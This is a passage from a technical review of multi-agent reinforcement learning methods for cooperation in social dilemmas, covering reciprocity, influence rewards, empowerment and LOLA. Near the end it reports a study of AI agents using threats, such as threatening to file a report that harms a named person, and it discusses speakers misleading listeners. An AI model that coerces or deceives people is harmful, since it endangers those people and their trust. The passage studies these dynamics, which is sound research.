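Here $N$ is a score for how much an agent's recent actions have helped or harmed others. The imitator's penalty is four times as large when its score differs from the innovator's by 2 as when it differs by 1. The penalty is the same whether the imitator's score is higher or lower, so an imitator loses reward if it keeps cleaning the river for a free-rider.

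This formula does not reward the imitator for changing the innovator's behaviour, so that change has to come from the innovator's own learning. In Cleanup, one innovator plays with four imitators. If the innovator cleans, the imitators clean too, and it eats some of the extra apples. If it stays in the field, they also stay, and the apples soon run out. The innovator can learn this only if the imitators respond within the same episode.

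### Two ways to score niceness

The simpler imitator uses a scoring rule that the researchers wrote by hand for each game. In Coins, an agent scores −1 for taking a coin of the other player's colour and 0 for anything else. In Cleanup, it scores 1 each time it removes waste. Harvest has no obvious measure, so the researchers scored each apple an agent ate by the number of other apples within two squares, up to three. This measure is rough, since eating three apples with one neighbour each scores the same as eating one apple with three neighbours.

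The second imitator learns its own measure with a *niceness network*, which estimates how the innovator's actions affect the imitator's return. It learns two quantities. $V(s)$ is the return the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if the innovator then takes action $a$. The niceness of the action is the difference:

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

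If the imitator expects a return of 20 and the innovator's next action raises this to 21, the action scores 1. The imitator needs to see the innovator's states and actions but not its rewards.

To check what the network had learned in Coins, Eccles and colleagues ran 100 episodes with trained agents. On average, the network gave a score of −0.35 when the innovator took the imitator's coin, −0.004 when it took its own coin and 0.007 when it took none. The imitator loses 2 points when the innovator takes its coin. The score is probably closer to zero because the network also gave negative scores to steps towards the coin, so the imitator's expected return had already fallen by the time the innovator reached it.

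### Provocation and forgiveness

Both kinds of imitator add up the scores of past actions, and older actions count less:

$$N_t = n_t + \gamma\, n_{t-1} + \gamma^2 n_{t-2} + \dots$$

This is the same kind of running sum as a reward trace. The discount $\gamma$ determines how long the imitator responds to a past offence. Suppose that the innovator in Coins takes one of the imitator's coins, which brings its hand-coded score to −1. About 50 coins appear in a 500-step episode, so the imitator may have to wait some 20 steps for a coin of the innovator's colour. By then the penalties, before any scaling, are as follows:

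| Discount $\gamma$ | Innovator's score after 20 steps | Penalty if the imitator leaves the coin | Penalty if it takes the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | −0.82 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the offence has almost faded from the innovator's score, and retaliating would make the imitator the worse offender. With $\gamma=0.99$, retaliating nearly evens the scores. Retaliation reduces the penalty only while the innovator's score is below −0.5, which is for 6 steps with $\gamma=0.9$ and 68 with $\gamma=0.99$. The innovator can therefore escape retaliation if the discount is low, but if it is high, the imitator can punish the innovator long after it has reformed. The innovator can't shorten this period by making amends, because this count has no positive scores.

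### Judging both players with one network

The niceness network is trained only on the innovator's actions and their effect on the imitator. To compare the two players, the imitator also uses this network to score its own actions, as if it were in the innovator's place. This works only if both players have the same possible states and actions, see a given state in the same way and have the same payoffs. Coins does not meet this condition, because each player has its own colour. Eccles and colleagues handled this by swapping the colours in what the innovator sees. They say the method is unsuitable for asymmetric games. Morri and colleagues later relaxed the condition for their own agents, which do not change rewards.

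Even with identical roles, the network can misjudge actions that the innovator hardly ever takes. If the innovator never fires its fining beam, for example, the network has no data on what a fine does. The researchers therefore added a second penalty, which grows as the imitator's policy $\pi_{\text{im}}$ departs from its estimate $\hat\pi_{\text{inn}}$ of the innovator's policy:

$$L = c\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{im}}(s),\, \hat\pi_{\text{inn}}(s)\right)$$

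The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is especially large when the imitator often takes an action that the innovator almost never takes.

The cooperation may therefore come from simple copying. Eccles and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by removing one part of the imitator at a time. With only the penalty for departing from the innovator's policy, the group did no better than selfish agents. With only the niceness reward, it often cooperated, but results varied more between runs. An imitator that copies a policy may learn over many episodes to act like the innovator, but it doesn't respond to the innovator's cleaning by cleaning more in the same episode, so the innovator gains nothing by cleaning first.

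### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Groups with imitators did better than selfish groups in all three games. *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same experiments, adds that every agent did better.

In Cleanup, the innovator sometimes went to the river and several imitators joined it. The agents contributed fairly equally, and the learned measure worked almost as well as the hand-coded one. In Harvest, the groups with imitators first got worse, as selfish groups do, then recovered because when an innovator took apples from sparse patches, it led the imitators to do the same. Imitators with the hand-coded measure recovered sooner and achieved higher returns. Those with the niceness network came close to stripping the orchard even after training. Eccles and colleagues suggest that scarcity may help here, since each agent's actions affect the others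 more when few apples are left.

In Coins, neither imitator got as close to full cooperation as approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues give no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They attribute the difference to the fact that switching between a fully cooperative and a fully selfish policy gives the co-player a much clearer signal than adjusting by degrees.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies a simpler game, in which players respond only to the co-player's last move. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by $c$ and raises the co-player's by $b$, and that the co-player's probability of cooperating is higher by $r$ after the player cooperates than after it defects. The player then loses $c$ and gets back $br$ from each extra act of cooperation, so cooperating is worthwhile only if $r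 > c/b$. In the example of Coins with one coin of each colour, a player who keeps to its own colour gives up 0.5 on average and the other gains 1.5, so $r$ would have to exceed one third. An imitator that responds late or only slightly could fall below this, and a selfish innovator would then do best to take every coin.

### What happens without the imitators

If the imitators in Cleanup are reciprocating, the innovator should affect what they do more than other agents do. Eccles and colleagues trained a separate network to predict every agent's actions from recorded games, and measured how strongly its predictions for one agent drew on information about another. Higher numbers mean more influence:

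| Group | Innovator on imitator | Imitator on innovator | Imitator on imitator | Innovator on innovator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents only | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Hand-coded imitators | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Niceness-network imitators | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |

The innovator's influence on the hand-coded imitators is unmistakable. The learned imitators' figure of 0.35 is only a little above the 0.27 between selfish agents, but clearly higher than the other figures in the same group. The measure also has no sign, so a high value could reflect a returned favour or any other reaction.

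The removal experiment is better evidence. Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, placed several copies of it in Cleanup and let them continue learning. The copies all knew how to clean, but none had a reward for matching the others. They soon went back to free-riding, and contributions and collective return fell. The innovator's cleaning had evidently depended on the imitators' response. It had not learned a lasting preference for helping the group, or a habit of reciprocating that could keep its own copies cooperating.

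A designer who wants cooperation to last would therefore have to keep reciprocators in the group. These experiments don't show how few would be enough, since only one agent in each group was selfish. They also don't show what a group of only imitators would do. Its members would match each other's niceness perfectly even if none of them cleaned.

### Keeping a balance of influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, replaced the matching of scores with a running account between two agents. Their agent, the *Reciprocator*, measures the *value influence* of each action, which is how much the action changes the other player's expected return compared with what the acting player usually does. Write $I_{\text{in}}$ for the co-player's influence on the Reciprocator and $I_{\text{out}}$ for the Reciprocator's influence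 on the co-player. The balance is

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I_{\text{in},t} - I_{\text{out},t}$$

and the intrinsic reward is

$$r^R_t = B_{t-1} \times I_{\text{out},t}$$

Suppose the co-player has done the Reciprocator more good than it has received in return, leaving a balance of 2. An action that raises the co-player's expected return by 0.5 then earns the Reciprocator an extra reward of 1. If the co-player's own action has no effect at that step, the balance falls to 1.5. With a balance of −2, an action that lowers the co-player's expected return by 0.5 also earns 1, and the balance rises to −1.5. Favours and punishments both move the balance toward zero, so neither should continue indefinitely. The balance doesn't fade with time, so the Reciprocator can wait for a suitable opportunity.

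The Reciprocator has to observe the full state of the game and every player's actions and rewards, which is more than an imitator needs. This lets it estimate each player's expected return from that player's own rewards, without assuming that the players are alike.

Zhou and colleagues tested it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. One opponent was model-free opponent shaping, a method that practises against many complete training runs to learn how to steer a co-player's learning. Each row shows the average reward of the agent named on the left:

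| Agent | Against a Reciprocator | Against a selfish learner | Against the shaping method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Selfish learner | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.88 |
| Shaping method | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.01 |

The Reciprocator led the selfish learner to cooperate and did not exploit it. The shaping method took much more from the selfish learner but gained only a slight advantage over the Reciprocator.

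These results came from calculating each strategy's expected reward exactly. When the agents had to learn from sampled rounds, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. As the selfish learner's cooperation became predictable, its actions matched the Reciprocator's predictions, so their measured influence fell towards zero. The intrinsic reward then weakened, and the Reciprocator began to exploit its co-player. The co-player defected more often in response, the balance became important again and cooperation returned. When influence is measured against usual behaviour, an agent that always cooperates eventually gets no credit for it. The niceness network also uses the innovator's habits as its baseline, but it measures both players against that baseline, so an imitator that stopped cooperating would still score lower than a reliably cooperative innovator.

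In Coins, a Reciprocator got a selfish learner to pick up more of its own coins, and both earned positive rewards. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with a reported score of about 2 for an earlier method that models how its co-player learns. Giving both players the intrinsic reward makes cooperation easier, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so the result with a selfish partner is more informative. Coins also requires little memory, because the current positions of players and coins often show what has just happened. The researchers have not tested the Reciprocator in games where agents must remember each other's behavior for longer, and they still set the weight on reciprocity by hand.

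### Paying for help

A Reciprocator returns a favour by finding an action in the game that helps the co-player. In Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, an agent instead gives away part of its own reward. The share that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a_j) - \bar Q_i}{(N-1)\left(Q_i^{\max} - Q_i^{\min}\right)}$$

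$Q_i(a_j)$ is agent $i$'s expected return given what $j$ actually did, and $\bar Q_i$ is the average expected return over the actions $i$ predicted $j$ might take. $Q_i^{\max}$ and $Q_i^{\min}$ are the expected returns for $j$'s most and least helpful actions, and $N$ is the number of agents. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing, so it can withhold a gift but cannot punish.

Suppose agent $i$ expects a return of 10 if the other agent cleans and 6 if it doesn't. If $i$ predicted a 25% chance of cleaning, its average expected return was 7, so when the other agent cleans, $i$ gives it $(10-7)/4$, or 75%, of its reward at that step. If $i$ predicted a 75% chance, it gives only 25%, so reliable help again earns less. When Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with the assumption that every action was equally likely, the average gift in Cleanup rose from 35% to 46%, and performance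 fell only slightly. The method may therefore work without accurate predictions, though agents give away less with them.

The agent sees the game from its own position and observes the others' actions but not their rewards. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents cooperated about 93% of the time. In a four-agent version of Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, but the other three compensated it for its work. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the group scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. That second group earned more in total, but two of its four members got nothing.

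Kong and colleagues also placed one of their agents with three programmed players, and it gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that always tried to eat. When it was placed with three selfish learners instead, its gifts led one of them to clean. An agent trained to maximise the group's total reward raised output by a similar amount, but by cleaning alone and earning nothing.

### Exchanging reward differences

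Kong and colleagues' gifts are a share of the giver's reward, so they grow and shrink with it. Many other methods have agents reward or penalise one another by fixed amounts, which can stop working if the game's own rewards change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) calculate the incentives from the rewards themselves in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. When an agent has done at least as well as it expected, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. Both agents then adjust the rewards they learn from.

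Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 to a lone defector and −3 to its victim. The defector reports 0, and the victim, whose average is −3, replies with −3. The defector adds this reply to its reward and the victim subtracts it, which swaps their rewards, so the defector learns from −3 and the victim from 0. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other agent does. The swap still works if all the payoffs are ten times larger.

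Altmann and colleagues tested their method in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and Harvest with twelve, running each experiment 20 times. With stable rewards, it did about as well as an older method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. When the rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, agents using the new method kept cooperating apart from brief dips, while cooperation under the older method usually broke down, sometimes falling below the level of selfish agents. Inequity-averse agents with Hughes and colleagues' weights never did better than selfish agents in Coins with changing rewards.

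These agents exchange information reciprocally, but they respond to differences in reward rather than to how others behave. They also depend on honest messages. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalise innocent agents, and that a defector can avoid the penalty for a time by not reporting its reward. They argue that the defector would gain no stable advantage, because it would also lose the benefits of the exchange. But the penalty exists only in the reward an agent learns from, so a selfish newcomer that ignored the messages and learned from its original reward would still have an incentive to defect. An imitator would respond to such a newcomer by becoming less cooperative.

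### Reciprocity with no reward for it

In some games, selfish agents learn to help each other without any intrinsic reward. In *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (Bakker, Everett and colleagues, 2021), four agents each process goods at a station along a supply chain. A station breaks down after a quarter of the items it processes, and repairing it takes two agents. Downstream agents first learned to repair the stations above them, since otherwise no goods arrived. The upstream agents then learned to return the help. When the researchers replaced one trained agent with one that had never learned to repair, its neighbour stopped repairing that agent's station.

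Bakker and colleagues regard this as tit-for-tat in the strong sense, but there is a simpler explanation. An agent whose own station is broken can't process goods, so it gains nothing by helping more arrive. It could stop helping for that reason alone, without tracking how its neighbour had behaved.

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) gives stronger evidence. In each training episode, Baker had agents share random proportions of their rewards and gave each agent only noisy information about who was sharing with whom. An agent unsure whether its co-player shared rewards with it had to judge from the co-player's behavior. Baker then tested the agents in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with no sharing and no uncertainty. They mostly cooperated with each other and defected more against a player that always defected than against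 one that always cooperated. When training used equal sharing and no uncertainty, agents never learned to reciprocate.

Baker also tested whether agents would respond to how a player had treated someone else. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the remaining one watched. One agent only watched until the final round, when it played against a player with a fixed strategy. It defected much more often if that player had been defecting against the other agent.

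Differences in how fast agents learn can also be enough to produce reciprocity, at least in a very simple setting. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish players, each with one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. The players ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but when their rates varied, they settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgave about half of all defections. Everyone became less forgiving at first, but the slow learners kept returning cooperation long enough for it to become profitable again. These players followed the exact slope of their average payoff, which an agent in Cleanup would have to estimate from noisy experience.

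Learning to cooperate is harder for a selfish agent when the reward for good conduct comes from strangers who have only heard about that conduct. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which one player decides how much to give another, who then publicly rates the giver. Their learner uses only public information to model how the others give and rate, and traces how each of its own gifts and ratings will eventually affect its reward. It reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation, while standard methods learned to give the same amount to everyone. The other players followed fixed rules that already rewarded a good reputation, so the learner only had to discover that cooperating was in its interest.

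## Agents rewarded for influencing what others do

A reciprocating agent gives its co-players a reason to cooperate because its behaviour depends on theirs. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tried rewarding this kind of dependence directly in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents receive an intrinsic reward whenever their actions change what other agents do next, whether or not the change helps anyone. Unlike inequity-averse agents, these agents do not need to see one another's rewards, and the designer does not have to define which actions are kind.

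### The size of a response

Suppose that agent $k$ acts first and agent $j$ sees the action before choosing its own. Agent $k$ calculates how likely each of $j$'s possible actions would have been if $k$ had acted differently. It then averages over all the actions it might have taken, weighting each by how likely it was given what $j$ could see. The average describes how $j$ would behave without taking $k$'s action into account:

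$$p(a_j \mid s_j) = \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\, p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)$$

The influence reward is the KL divergence between $j$'s actual policy and this average, added up over all the other agents:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j),\; p(a_j \mid s_j)\big)$$

Agent $k$ learns from $\alpha e_k + \beta c_k$, where $e_k$ is the reward from the game and the two weights set the balance.

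For example, suppose that $k$ cleans the river half the time and eats apples the other half. If $k$ has just cleaned, $j$ cleans with probability 0.9, and if $k$ has just eaten, $j$ cleans with probability 0.1. On average, $j$ cleans with probability 0.5. When $k$ cleans, its influence reward is therefore

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Agent $k$ gets the same reward for eating. If $j$ ignored $k$, the reward would be zero. But if $j$ did the opposite, cleaning with probability 0.1 after $k$ cleaned and 0.9 after $k$ ate, the reward would again be 0.37, because the formula measures how strongly $j$ responds, regardless of direction.

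Averaged over $k$'s actions, the influence reward equals the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action helps to predict the other:

$$I(A_k; A_j \mid s) = \sum_{a_k} p(a_k \mid s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s),\; p(a_j \mid s)\big)$$

Jaques and colleagues reward each action separately so the agent can tell which one had the effect. Other measures of the difference between the two distributions worked about as well.

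Mutual information is zero if either agent always does the same thing, which is awkward for a reward meant to encourage cooperation. With $j$ responding as in the first example, the reward changes as $k$ becomes a more reliable cleaner:

| How often $k$ cleans | Reward for cleaning | Reward for eating | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

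An agent that cleans 90% of the time gets about fifty times as much influence reward when it doesn't clean as when it does. The game's reward may outweigh this, but the influence reward alone favours unpredictable agents.

### Movement as a signal

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in five-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest, using A3C and networks with memory. In the first experiment, some agents were influencers and the rest could only be influenced, because two agents cannot each act before the other. The influencers had direct access to the other agents' policies. One influencer worked best in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

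The researchers compared these groups with ordinary selfish agents and with selfish agents that could see everyone's actions but got no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, and the influence reward significantly raised collective returns in both games.

Jaques and colleagues then looked at a high-scoring Cleanup group with one influencer. The other agents wandered about while they waited for apples to grow. The influencer stood still except when it had an apple to fetch, so its movement became a signal that apples were present. In one episode, it set off towards an apple that another agent could not see, which changed what that agent was likely to do next. In another, the influencer turned away from the orchard, which signalled to an agent that had been cleaning the river, and could not see the apples, that none had grown. They compare this to the waggle dance with which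 bees show one another where to find food.

The formula helps to explain the behaviour because an action earns influence reward only if the other agent could not have predicted it from its own view. If the influencer had always moved, its movements would have carried no information about apples, and selfish agents would have had little reason to respond.

It is less clear that the influencer was cooperating. An agent that moves only to fetch apples is presumably leaving the cleaning to others. It gave up little reward by signaling, though its signals may have saved the cleaners some wasted trips. Jaques and colleagues infer cooperation from the group's higher return, which is reasonable because apples grow only if somebody cleans, but that return doesn't show that the influencer gave up any of its own reward to help. The best Cleanup setting also gave the influence reward to the agents being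 influenced, so they had an extra incentive to respond.

### Messages and learned models

In the second experiment, every agent sent one symbol at each step, and all the others received it at the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning. Each agent had one policy for acting, trained only on the game's reward, and another for choosing symbols, trained with a reward for influencing the listeners' actions. Selfish agents usually fail to learn to use such a channel. In the comparison group, which had no influence reward, messages had almost no connection with what listeners did next.

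With the influence reward, groups earned more for most of training, and agents used their symbols more consistently to indicate their own actions. In Cleanup, groups did best when the symbol policy was trained on influence alone. But messages mattered only occasionally. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, and its symbols corresponded closely to the listeners' next actions only in those steps.

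For the third experiment, Jaques and colleagues removed access to other agents' policies. Each agent instead learned a model that predicted the others' next actions from their previous ones and from its own view of the game. It used this model to estimate how they would have responded to each action it could have taken. All the agents could now influence one another, because the model measured an action's effect on what the others did at the next step. An agent was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see, since its predictions about agents out of view were less accurate. This may also have encouraged agents to stay close together.

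Learning to predict others can improve an agent's play even without a reward for influence. The comparison group therefore had the same model but no influence reward, and it did better than ordinary selfish agents but worse than the influence agents. The supplement to the 2018 paper lists the final collective returns from all three experiments, next to the figures that Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity-averse agents:

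| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned models | 392 | 588 |

No version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in both games. The agents with learned models did better than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and worse in Harvest, and the other two versions did the reverse. Each influence result is the best from a search over many settings, with five random seeds.

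Like Hughes and colleagues before them, Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Such runs have high returns because one fewer agent is depleting the apples. When Jaques and colleagues instead multiplied each group's return by a measure of equality, the influence agents still scored higher than the selfish comparison groups.

### Influence that does not help

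The influence reward does not include the other agent's welfare. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others "in a non-cooperative way", and that the results may depend on the game and on the weight given to influence. In Harvest, for instance, an agent could gain influence by firing its fining beam if this made others run away.

One of the researchers' own tests shows how much the effect of the influence reward depends on the game. One agent is trapped in a box, and another can either let it out or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward did so in 88% of episodes. But opening the box was both the most helpful thing the agent could do and an obvious way to gain influence, and it interrupted eating only for a moment. The test shows that the reward works as designed, but showing whether influence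 leads to kindness would require a game in which the most influential action did harm.

One reason to expect some overlap between influencing others and helping them is that a trapped agent can hardly respond to anything, so an agent rewarded for influence over many steps benefits from keeping others free to act. But as long as they can respond, it gains nothing from their being well off.

Later researchers have mostly used influence rewards in fully cooperative tasks, where all agents share one reward. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Du, Ye and colleagues reward agents for reaching situations where their actions can affect what happens to others. In *PIMAEX* (2025), Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues have agents reward their peers for influence that leads to unfamiliar situations. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent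 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the agents' influence on the same key parts of the environment.

Influence can do harm even when agents share a reward. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two predators chasing prey. One predator can step aside to let the other reach a better position, or it can block the other and force it off its route. Blocking has a large effect on the other predator but makes a catch less likely. *MAGIC* therefore multiplies the influence reward by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team is doing better than expected.

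In their predator–prey game, the full method had a return of 57.6, compared with 47.3 without this multiplier. On three maps from the video game StarCraft, it won 88.8% of battles on average, compared with 84.4% without the multiplier and 75.6% with no influence reward. Unfiltered influence was therefore still useful when the agents had the same goal. It helped more when measured over three steps instead of one, because the benefit of stepping aside may come only later.

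The multiplier depends on how the whole team is doing, so an agent can get credit for influence that had nothing to do with the team's success. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, instead combines an agent's influence on another's action with the value of that action to the team, compared with what the other agent would usually do. This gives an agent credit for prompting helpful actions and discourages it from prompting harmful ones.

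Neither correction is easy to apply in a social dilemma, because there is no team reward. Replacing it with the agent's own reward teaches the agent to influence others for its own benefit. Replacing it with the group's total reward requires the agent to know everyone's rewards, a requirement the influence reward was meant to avoid.

### Why a listener might follow a harmful message

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid this problem. A listener's actions are trained only on the game's reward, and nothing forces it to respond to a symbol, so it should learn to respond only if the symbol contains information that helps it earn more reward. As evidence, they report that agents that were influenced more also earned more across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

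The argument is about the listener's reward and doesn't cover the group's reward, which is at stake in a social dilemma. In Harvest, a message that reveals a full patch helps the agent that receives it, but may also help it strip the patch, which would hurt everyone else.

A listener can also learn to follow messages that are only useful on average. Suppose that when the listener follows a symbol, it gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 5 points the other time. It still gains 0.4 points on average, so it learns to comply even if the speaker benefits each time the listener loses. Jaques and colleagues point out that a speaker who lies would lose influence in repeated play, though perhaps not in a single encounter. In this example, occasional lies would persist even in repeated play unless the listener could tell when to expect them.

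Threats are another difficulty. If an agent in Harvest fined anyone who ignored a certain symbol, the others would learn to obey to protect their own rewards. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests how well AI agents can use threats. The researchers give one agent tools that fit its role but can also put pressure on another agent, and they don't hint at this use. For example, the agent can file a report that puts a named person's finances or reputation at risk, then threaten to file a second. The other agent is free to ignore the threat but may be better off giving in.

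The correlations do not rule out these problems. In some runs, the agents might simply have learned better, which would lead to both better listeners and higher rewards without one causing the other. A stronger test would replace the messages with random symbols after training and measure how much reward the listeners and the rest of the group lost.

### Attempts to repeat the results

The influence reward has done less well in other researchers' experiments with social dilemmas. In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined a form of it with curiosity, a reward for encountering the unexpected, and trained agents with PPO in Cleanup and Harvest. The experiments did not show conclusively that intrinsic rewards made a difference, and PPO failed completely in Harvest. However, Heemskerk did not tune the settings, while Jaques and colleagues had searched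 widely for good ones.

Kong and colleagues compared their gift-giving agents with influence agents. Over five training runs, the influence reward hardly improved the collective return in Coins or Cleanup. Their version of Cleanup was harder than the original because the agents had no cleaning beam and had to walk to each piece of waste.

Neither study is a close replication. The documentation for an open-source version of the games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), gives results only for untuned PPO. It lists A3C, the algorithm used in the original experiments, as untested. The 2018 results may therefore be correct for A3C with carefully chosen settings, but the later studies suggest that adding the reward to another algorithm or a modified game is not enough to produce cooperation.

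### Influence and empowerment

Influence over others is related to an older intrinsic reward called *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions could affect its own future. Formally, empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its later state, taken over all ways of choosing those actions. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment because it is based on an agent's effect on other agents' actions.

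Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, while the influence reward depends on what it actually does. In the earlier example, an agent that always cleaned got no influence reward, although it could have changed its co-player's behaviour by eating. Choosing each action half the time would have given a mutual information of 0.37, the highest possible in that example. The agent's empowerment over its co-player would therefore be 0.37 however often it cleaned.

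*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to several agents at once. Each agent calculates how much control it has over its own future and treats the others' actions as interference. An agent can be egoistic and maximise its own empowerment, or altruistic and maximise another agent's, a choice the influence reward does not offer.

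In one experiment, two agents each turned a pendulum, and an elastic cord joined the tips. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one back. When they were about equally strong, they could get upright together. With an altruistic partner, an agent could get upright in many cases where it could not have with an egoistic one. A simulated flock of 125 egoistic agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions, because agents that align with their neighbours lose control over their own heading.

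These experiments show that agents seeking control can either cooperate or dominate one another, depending on their relative strength. They do not show how empowerment would work in Cleanup, because they had no free-riding and no game reward to give up.

Maximising another agent's empowerment can also harm a third agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 layouts in which an assistant that maximised a user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of the two, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. This raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's. A designer who uses empowerment to encourage helpfulness still has to decide how much weight to give each agent's empowerment.

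### What influence lacks as reciprocity

Unlike reciprocity, which depends on how others have treated an agent, the influence reward depends on how they respond to its actions. The reward gives the agent no reason to favor a co-player that cleans over one that free-rides if both respond equally strongly.

Jaques and colleagues suggested a step towards reciprocity, in which agents could estimate how their actions affect another agent's expected return. They called this a form of empathy. Unlike the original reward, this kind of influence distinguishes help from harm, and Zhou and colleagues later built their Reciprocators around it.

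Eccles and colleagues found with their imitators that reciprocity produces influence, but influence does not necessarily lead to reciprocity. An agent receives the same influence reward, 0.37, with a co-player that cleans with probability 0.9 after the agent cleans and 0.1 after it eats as with one that has those probabilities reversed. The first co-player returns enough cooperation to satisfy Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, unless cleaning greatly reduces the agent's own reward. With the second, the agent does better to leave the cleaning to its co-player.

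The influence reward might still help reciprocity start. An agent cannot learn that cleaning brings cooperation in return if no other agent responds to it, and the others have no reason to learn to respond while everyone stays in the apple field. An influence reward encourages agents to try actions that get a response, and rewarding the influenced agents as well, as in the best Cleanup setting, encourages them to respond. The game's own reward could then reinforce the responses that benefit both sides. Jaques and colleagues did not test whether their agents treated cleaners differently from free-riders, so there is no evidence that this happened. A designer who tried this would probably have to reduce the influence reward as cooperation became reliable, because an agent would then have the most influence by ceasing to cooperate.

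## Agents that anticipate how their partners learn

An influence reward encourages an agent to change what its co-players do next. An agent also changes what its co-players learn, and because this affects its own later rewards, it matters even to a selfish agent. If the agent always defects, a co-player that learns will come to defect too, and both will receive little reward. If it cooperates only in return for cooperation, the co-player can learn that cooperating brings more reward. An independent learner's updates do not account for this effect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) added a term for it to the update rule. Two agents that used the new rule usually learned tit-for-tat, without being programmed to reciprocate or rewarded for doing so.

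### Including the co-player's next update

The method goes by the initials of the paper's title, LOLA. An agent's policy depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that learning adjusts. Write $\theta_1$ for the agent's parameters and $\theta_2$ for the co-player's. Their expected returns, $V_1$ and $V_2$, depend on both. An independent learner changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1$ and treats $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise the return it will get after the co-player's next update:

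$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}$$

The step $\Delta\theta_2$ is the one an independent learner would take to raise its own return, and $\eta$ sets its size. If each agent has just one parameter, the LOLA update is approximately

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}\right]$$

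where $\delta$ is the agent's own learning rate. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary update. The second multiplies how much the agent gains when the co-player's parameter rises by how much the agent's own parameter affects the direction in which the co-player learns.

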